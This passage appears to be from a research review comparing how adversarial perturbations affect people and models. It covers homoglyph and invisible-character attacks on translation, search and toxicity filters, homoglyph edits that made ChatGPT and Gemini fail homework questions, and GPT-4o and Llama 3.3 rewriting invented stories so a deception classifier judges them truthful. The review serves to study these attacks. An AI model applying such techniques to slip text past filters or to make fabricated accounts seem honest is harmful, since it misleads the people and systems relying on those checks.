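The inference is weaker for homoglyphs, because a font may draw two similar characters differently. Boucher and colleagues chose theirs from an official Unicode list of characters meant to share a shape. To test a defence, they turned each altered text into a picture, had a program read the letters back from it, and gave the result to the translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, but only most of those that used homoglyphs. The program misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, which suggests that some looked at least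 slightly different in the picture, though people might still overlook such differences.

The defence works because it gives the model roughly what a reader sees. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the optical character recognition (OCR) software sometimes misread characters.

### Readers who receive a different text

The text does change for people who depend on software that processes the character codes. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. The same visible phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues report that changes to encoding could also control the results of particular searches on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

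Whether a person is affected depends on whether they paste or retype the search term. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) imagines someone who copies a drug's name from a social media post and pastes it into a search engine. If the name contains hidden changes, the top results may be pages that contain the same changes and praise the drug. Someone who retypes the name would get ordinary results. The person who pastes it has read the name correctly, but the results may mislead them about the drug. The scenario doesn't show how many people would be deceived.

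Readers of a machine translation can also see a different message from the one shown in the original. In one example from Boucher and colleagues, an English instruction appears to say "Send money to account 1234", but the computer stores the digits in reverse order, so the French translation says 4321. The number looks normal in both languages, so neither reader has reason to suspect a change. Moderators who rely on translations of posts in a language they don't speak face a similar risk.

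Screen readers, which turn text into speech for blind people, also work from the stored text. A homoglyph could make the software mispronounce a word, spell it out or skip a letter, depending on the program. Boucher and colleagues did not test screen readers, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Their claim that the changes "preserve semantic meaning perfectly" applies only to people who read the original text by sight.

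### Altered letters that people can still read

Many people alter letters visibly, as in "1337" for "leet", old internet slang. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people and models cope with such text. A program replaced randomly chosen letters in one of three ways. The easiest version added an accent mark, the second used a Unicode variant of the same letter, and the third used a character with a similar shape, which could turn an "h" into a "b".

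Six university staff and students typed what they thought the original sentences were. The models did other tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or converting spelling to pronunciation.

| Who was tested | Characters altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six readers | 80% | Recovered at least 93% of characters on average, in every version |
| Three programs that label parts of speech | 40% | Scored below 60% of their result on clean text |
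| A program that converts spelling to pronunciation | 10% | Performed 40% worse |
| A toxicity classifier | 90% | Performed 30% worse |

The largest loss for any model was 82%. The toxicity classifier lost less, partly because its scoring gives half of the maximum score for guessing.

These figures measure different abilities, since the people restored letters and the models labelled text. Restoring 93% of characters may also leave many words wrong. If errors fell at random, a reader would get only about 70% of five-letter words completely right (0.93⁵). The share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in a few difficult words. People also made mistakes when copying unaltered text, reproducing 72.5% of sentences exactly. They reproduced 75% of sentences with accent marks exactly, so the accents evidently did them little or no harm.

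People found accent marks much easier than the more varied replacements, but the models' losses were almost the same for both. This is better evidence that people and models process text differently. To a model that had learned each character as a separate symbol, an accented "c" was no closer to an ordinary "c" than a character that looked less like it.

Eger and colleagues found that numbers were especially hard for people to recover. A reader who can't make out one letter of "workers" can guess it from the rest of the sentence, but can rarely guess a digit this way. Someone can therefore read most of a text correctly and still get a price or a date wrong.

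### Where legibility breaks down

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which people can no longer read altered words. They collected 30,320 judgments from 150 online participants, after turning away 686 others who failed a first quality check. Participants saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original or a surrounding sentence, and said which was more legible, or that both or neither could be read. Later rounds used pairs that were harder to compare.

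The researchers found no fixed number of changes at which words became illegible. A simple statistical model predicted with 68% accuracy whether people would call a word legible, based on the share of letters altered and how far down a ranking of look-alikes each replacement came. A model trained on pictures of the words reached 87%. Legibility therefore depends heavily on which letters change and what their replacements look like, so limits such as "two characters per sentence" are crude.

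A replacement can also turn one word into another, such as "man" into "ban", without participants noticing. The result is legible but has the wrong meaning. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters to make this less likely. It could still happen with longer words, and they couldn't detect it because participants didn't type the word they thought they had read.

The lack of context also makes the study strict, since a sentence often helps people work out a damaged word. Seth and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower limit on legibility. Context may also partly explain why they describe the same kind of Unicode variants as very hard to read when the program alters many letters, while Eger and colleagues found in 2019 that people recovered at least 93% of characters. The 2019 readers had whole sentences to work from, and about a fifth of the letters were intact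 at the highest level of alteration.

Seth and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to restore 1,000 altered words that people had judged legible. GPT-3 did worse as the share of altered letters grew, and worse on these words than on the same words altered by the 2019 method. This suggests a gap between people and the model, but the tasks differed again, because people had only judged whether the words were legible and had not been asked to restore them.

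Accent marks badly reduced the performance of the models of 2019 but had a negligible effect on a toxicity detector that Seth and colleagues tested, because its tokenizer removed most of the accents before the model received the text. Some of these weaknesses therefore depend on a simple preprocessing step rather than on how well a model understands language.

### Respellings that add a meaning

People also invent respellings that mean more than the original word. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) collected altered words from social media, including "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans". Readers can easily identify the party, but they also see the insult. Among tweets found by searching for "democrats", 67% were negative, compared with 87% when the search included respellings.

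Le and colleagues define a perturbation as a word with the same sound and meaning but a different spelling. They could not measure meaning automatically, so they used similar sound and a small number of changed letters instead. By this test, "democRATs" means the same as "democrats", even though its writer chose the capitals to add meaning. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the words in a text with such respellings, the accuracy of Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, fell by nearly 10%. They did not ask readers whether the altered texts still meant the same or seemed more hostile.

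### Homework questions and current language models

Newer language models can often read text with altered characters. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework into ChatGPT or Gemini. Swapping characters alone didn't work well. Both models could answer a well-known question about irrational numbers even with nearly every character altered, which the researchers thought made it difficult for people to read.

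Alexander and colleagues suspected that the models recognised textbook questions and filled in the damaged parts from memory. To test this, they changed the 8-gallon jug in a classic puzzle to a 6-gallon jug and wrote the 6 with an unusual look-alike character. Gemini solved the original 8-gallon version instead.

The researchers report that they could make the models fail on all 69 questions they tested, altering about three characters on average. They kept trying until a model failed, which took up to 12 attempts on one question, so this isn't the failure rate a student would see. Some failures needed no altered characters, so the new wording must sometimes have been enough. The researchers report no comparison with the same reworded questions in ordinary characters, which would show how much the look-alikes contributed.

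Some of the failures are also mild. In one, the researchers asked whether the product of 7x and y is irrational, and ChatGPT proved the claim for x and y instead. Both claims are true, so its verdict was still right. In another, ChatGPT said some symbols seemed not to have displayed correctly, then solved the textbook problem.

Alexander and colleagues describe the changes as unnoticeable to people, but they did not test any students. They chose characters they found easy to read themselves, and they acknowledge that some look-alikes are clearly different from the originals. A student who had trouble reading an altered character might also misread the question, and a student using a screen reader might not hear the number at all.

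### Scrambled text that models can restore

Language models may do better than people when a word's letters are all present but in the wrong order. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested models on passages with scrambled words. The table shows the share of the scrambling each model undid, measured by the number of single-character corrections the passage still needed.

| Model | Every word fully scrambled | First and last letters left in place |
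|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 90.2% |
| text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | 37.4% | 89.0% |
| Falcon-180b, an openly available model | 13.3% | 87.6% |

A fully scrambled passage needed about 135 corrections on average, while GPT-4's unscrambled version needed fewer than five. All four models did well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but only GPT-4 did nearly as well when those letters were scrambled too.

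These results compare models with one another, so they don't show that GPT-4 is better at this than people. Eger and colleagues considered fully shuffled letters much harder for people than look-alikes, but did not test this. The hard-to-read homework question from 2026 suggests the same, though it is a single example and no one measured how well people could read it. A fair comparison would give people and models the same scrambled passages and score their answers the same way.

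Look-alikes likely cause trouble because a homoglyph that the model doesn't recognise removes a letter from the word, whereas scrambling keeps every letter. The model must then use context to infer the missing character, which usually works for a letter in a common word but can fail for a number that someone has deliberately changed. Unfamiliar tokens alone can't explain the trouble, because scrambling disrupts tokens too.

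## Emotion, honesty and intent

A reader can understand every word of a story and still misjudge whether its writer is honest. Sentiment labels for altered reviews measure whether readers still recognise an opinion, but not whether they believe the reviewer. Two studies have examined how rewriting a text affects judgments of its honesty. Both used paraphrases, in which a person or a language model rewrites most of the text, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the difference at once.

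The two studies cover a writer's intent only where it overlaps with honesty. Lepori and Firestone's speech experiments tested which words listeners heard, not what they thought the speaker meant to achieve.

### Recalled and invented stories

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used 505 stories from a public collection called Hippocorpus. In 243 stories, people described a memorable event from the previous six months. The writers of the other 262 read a short summary of someone else's event and made up a story about it. The researchers call the first set of stories truthful and the second deceptive. The second set may differ from lies told to gain something, because its writers were only following instructions.

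GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, rewrote the invented stories to make them seem truthful, while the recalled stories did not change. One version of the instructions let the model choose its method. The other told it to add details that nobody could check, and in one story it added a secluded forest and a moonlit lake to the description of a rented log cabin.

The 981 participants each rated ten stories, which gave about three ratings per story. They knew that some stories were invented, but not that a program had rewritten any. Some participants rated how truthful each story seemed, from 0 to 10. Others rated only how detailed each story was, because earlier research had found that people tell truths from lies better when they concentrate on detail.

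| What readers rated | Version of the invented stories | Recalled stories, average | Invented stories, average | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Original | 6.00 | 6.13 | −0.07 |
| Truthfulness | Rewritten freely | 5.88 | 6.34 | −0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Rewritten with uncheckable details | 6.38 | 6.50 | −0.07 |
| Detail | Original | 6.73 | 6.23 | 0.30 |
| Detail | Rewritten freely | 6.86 | 6.55 | 0.21 |
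| Detail | Rewritten with uncheckable details | 6.37 | 5.99 | 0.23 |

A positive gap means readers rated recalled stories higher, as they should if they can tell the difference. The two gaps for uncheckable details are recalculated from the averages, because the published values (−0.22 and 0.09) don't match those averages.

Readers who rated truthfulness couldn't tell invented stories from recalled ones even before the rewriting. The paper's abstract lists the gap of −0.07 as a result for rewritten stories, but in the full results it belongs to the originals. After the free rewriting, invented stories seemed reliably more truthful than recalled ones, though the effect was small. The invented stories gained 0.21 points, while the unchanged recalled stories lost 0.12. Invented stories rewritten with uncheckable details gained 0.37 points, but the unchanged recalled stories gained 0.38. Differences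 between groups of readers can therefore produce shifts as large as any that the rewriting caused.

Readers who rated detail could tell the original stories apart slightly better than chance, with a gap of 0.30. After the free rewriting, the gap was 0.21 and no longer differed reliably from zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the rewriting had made this method ineffective. But the 99% confidence interval for the second gap runs from −0.02 to 0.44, which includes 0.30, so the first experiment can't establish that the rewriting made readers any worse at the task.

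### Fitting the rewrite to the judge

Two classifiers trained on other stories from Hippocorpus were also tested on the same rewritten stories. One, a small language model, correctly classified 78% of the original stories, 71% of the free versions and 77% of the versions with uncheckable details. The other, a simpler program that counts words and short phrases, was 64% accurate before the rewriting and 64% to 65% accurate afterwards.

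Both sets of instructions had asked for stories that would seem truthful to people. In a second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a rewrite works better when it is tailored to its judge, human or machine. GPT-4o, a newer model, rewrote each invented story twice. For one version, the researchers told it that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. For the other, they described the word-counting classifier, listed the ten terms it relied on most (including "ago", "recent" and "day") and gave the classifier's estimate of how likely the story was to be true. GPT-4o had one attempt at each version and no feedback. Another 302 people rated how detailed the stories were.

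| Who the rewrite was meant to fool | Gap in readers' detail ratings, in standard deviations | Accuracy of the word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original stories, first experiment) | 0.30 | 64% |
| Readers | −0.04 | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite worked only on its intended target, either readers or the classifier. The difference between the two gaps for readers was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The classifier correctly identified 80% of the original invented stories but only 55% of those rewritten to fool it. This lowered its overall accuracy to chance, because it never correctly identified more than about half of the recalled stories.

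The last row of the table bears most directly on whether changes that fool machines also affect people. Rewrites that lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance left readers able to tell the stories apart about as well as before, so the test found no transfer from machine to people. The classifier was crude, though, and rewrites designed to fool a more capable one might affect readers more.

The success of the rewrites meant for readers is limited evidence about perceived honesty, because nobody in the second experiment rated it. A language model told to think about detail produced stories that people rated as more detailed, but the idea that those people would also have believed the writers more is inferred from earlier research. About a third of the change in the gap came from the unchanged recalled stories, which scored 7.07 in one condition and 6.87 in the other. Length may also have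 contributed, since the rewrites meant for readers averaged 242 words and those meant for the classifier averaged 215.

To check that the rewriting had preserved the meaning, the researchers asked 244 other people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each story followed realistically from the summary it was based on. The originals averaged 3.89, the rewrites meant for readers 3.83 and those meant for the classifier 3.85. This is a loose check because the summaries were only two or three sentences long, so a rewrite could add a storm or lake that the original writer never mentioned and still fit the summary.

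### People and a language model against the same classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared attacks by 330 people with an equal number by Llama 3.3, an openly available language model. Each attacker rewrote a shortened Hippocorpus story to reverse a classifier's verdict, making an invented story seem truthful or a recalled one seem invented. Attackers had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. They were instructed to keep the story's meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length.

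The researchers measured the classifier's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen recalled story as more truthful than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The AUC was 0.86 before rewriting, 0.59 after people's rewrites and 0.77 after the language model's.

These figures understate the damage because the AUC of 0.86 is for all 505 test stories, while the attackers worked only on the 262 that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. Within that group, every recalled story must have scored higher than every invented one, so the AUC before the attacks was 1.

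| Result | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented stories that the classifier then judged truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Recalled stories that the classifier then judged deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| AUC after the attacks | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The language model reversed nine out of ten verdicts on invented stories but still did less damage to the AUC, because the AUC depends on the order of the scores, not on which side of 50% they fall. Each attack ended as soon as the verdict changed, so many invented stories finished only moderately "truthful". The recalled stories mostly kept their high scores because the language model rarely managed to make them look invented. A recalled story therefore still outscored an invented one in 77% of pairs.

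The language model's rewording made stories look more truthful to this classifier even when the model wasn't asked to do so. As a control, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama 3.3 paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. After a single paraphrase, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the invented stories truthful, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when the model was told to fool it. Some of that 35.4% may reflect the choice of stories, since scores selected for being extreme tend to become less extreme after any change. With recalled stories, neither instruction had much effect on the first attempt (0.8% for plain paraphrasing and 0% for the attack).

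People used fewer words about thinking when they wanted a story to seem truthful and more when they wanted it to seem invented. This matches a theory that real memories contain more sensory detail and less reasoning. One person tried to sound like a liar by being callous, writing that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Llama 3.3 used fewer words about thinking for both goals.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how lies read, even if they can't explain it. The experiment gives this some support, but the attackers could also have learned from the feedback how to change this particular classifier's output. The classifier was unreliable outside Hippocorpus, with an accuracy between 51% and 59% on four other collections, including hotel reviews and court testimony. A "truthful" label may therefore mean little more than that a text resembles the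 recalled stories in Hippocorpus.

These results don't show whether people found the rewritten stories honest. A separate group of 349 raters saw each story beside its summary, but they rated only how realistically the story followed from the summary, on a 5-point scale. People's rewrites averaged 3.15, the originals 3.56 and the language model's rewrites 3.66. The researchers took low ratings as a sign that a rewrite had lost the original meaning, so they removed the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites. They removed none of the language model's rewrites.

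The human success rates therefore exclude the rewrites that differed most from the originals. If those rewrites were also the most likely to fool the classifier, removing them made people look less effective than they were. The ratings may also favour fluent writing, which would explain why the language model's versions scored at least as well as the stories they came from.

The 2025 study collected honesty ratings, but only for rewrites made in a single attempt. The 2026 attackers could try ten times with feedback, but nobody rated how honest the results seemed. Asking new readers of the 2026 rewrites whether they believed the writer would show whether stories that fool the classifier also fool people. Pfründer and colleagues propose a different experiment, in which people rewrite stories to mislead human judges.

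### Feelings and first impressions from pictures

Apparently nobody has tested whether subtle perturbations can make a face look more trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues left this question open in 2023 after finding a small bias with pairs of photographs. Four searches of arXiv, one of PubMed and one of the wider web found no experiment in which people rated emotion, trustworthiness or attractiveness in pictures with imperceptible adversarial changes. These searches could have missed a study, particularly one that describes its method in other terms.

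Several studies have shown people adversarially perturbed faces, but asked about things other than emotion, honesty or intent. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) had groups of 11 people judge whether each face had been digitally altered. For one attack, the majority was right about 47% of the faces at the weakest setting and 68% at a setting two and a half times as strong. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) asked people whether perturbations were conspicuous and spoiled the image. In *Face-Off* (2020), which covers perturbations that stop software from recognising a face, 40% of respondents had no problem with uploading at least one perturbed portrait to social media. A perturbation could make a face seem slightly less trustworthy without changing a viewer's answers to any of these questions.

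Other studies asked about feelings or first impressions, but did not limit the changes to ones too small to see. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) is the closest in form to the paired task. Its 54 participants compared pairs of faces and said which looked more trustworthy, dominant or attractive. Three people judged each pair. They could also say they couldn't tell the difference, and this answer was treated as a sign that the edit had made no visible change. An imperceptible perturbation would count as a failure by that standard. The option also lets people avoid guessing, whereas the paired task forces them to choose.

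*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) used a model that predicts how pleasant and how arousing a picture is to guide edits to photographs from a standard collection. The edits aimed to make the photographs less arousing and move their pleasantness towards a chosen level. The analysis covered 56 people, who rated pleasantness, arousal and image quality. A picture can keep its quality after an obvious edit, so the quality ratings can't show whether people would have noticed the changes.

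*GANalyze* (2019) let an image generator change pictures freely so that a second model would rate them as more or less pleasant. To raise the rating, the generator often added colour, blurred the background or made the sky bluer. To lower the rating, it often turned the subject's gaze away from the camera. People could see and describe these changes, much like the animal features that robust models add to photographs.

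Models that recognise emotion can be easy to mislead. In *EmoCAM*, Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (2024) studied EmoNet, a network trained to predict the emotion a picture evokes. EmoNet labelled one photograph "Joy" with 92.9% confidence, but when the researchers pasted a rugby ball over one person's head, the label changed to "Excitement", with 66.1% confidence. The ball was in plain view, and the researchers did not ask anyone how the altered picture made them feel. *Lie to Me* describes less visible attacks on software that reads emotions from faces. These attacks are meant to keep a person's feelings private from the software, and they succeed when its answer changes, whatever people see in the face.

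The best reason to think that a subtle change could affect trust comes from research that based its changes on people's judgments rather than on an adversarial network. In the first experiment of *The dual nature of the human face*, people judged partly hidden faces, which showed which areas made a face look trustworthy or dominant. In the second, the researchers slightly raised or lowered the contrast of those areas in whole faces. The paper reports that this "powerfully and reliably rigged" both impressions, although the person remained easy to recognise and the expression did not change drastically. Those are much looser limits than a maximum change of 2 brightness levels.

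To answer the question from 2023, researchers could train networks to predict people's ratings of faces and adapt the cat-and-truck version of the paired task. They would perturb one copy of a face to look more trustworthy and the other to look more dominant, then ask participants a question about each trait. These questions would make more sense to participants than asking which omelette looks like a cat.
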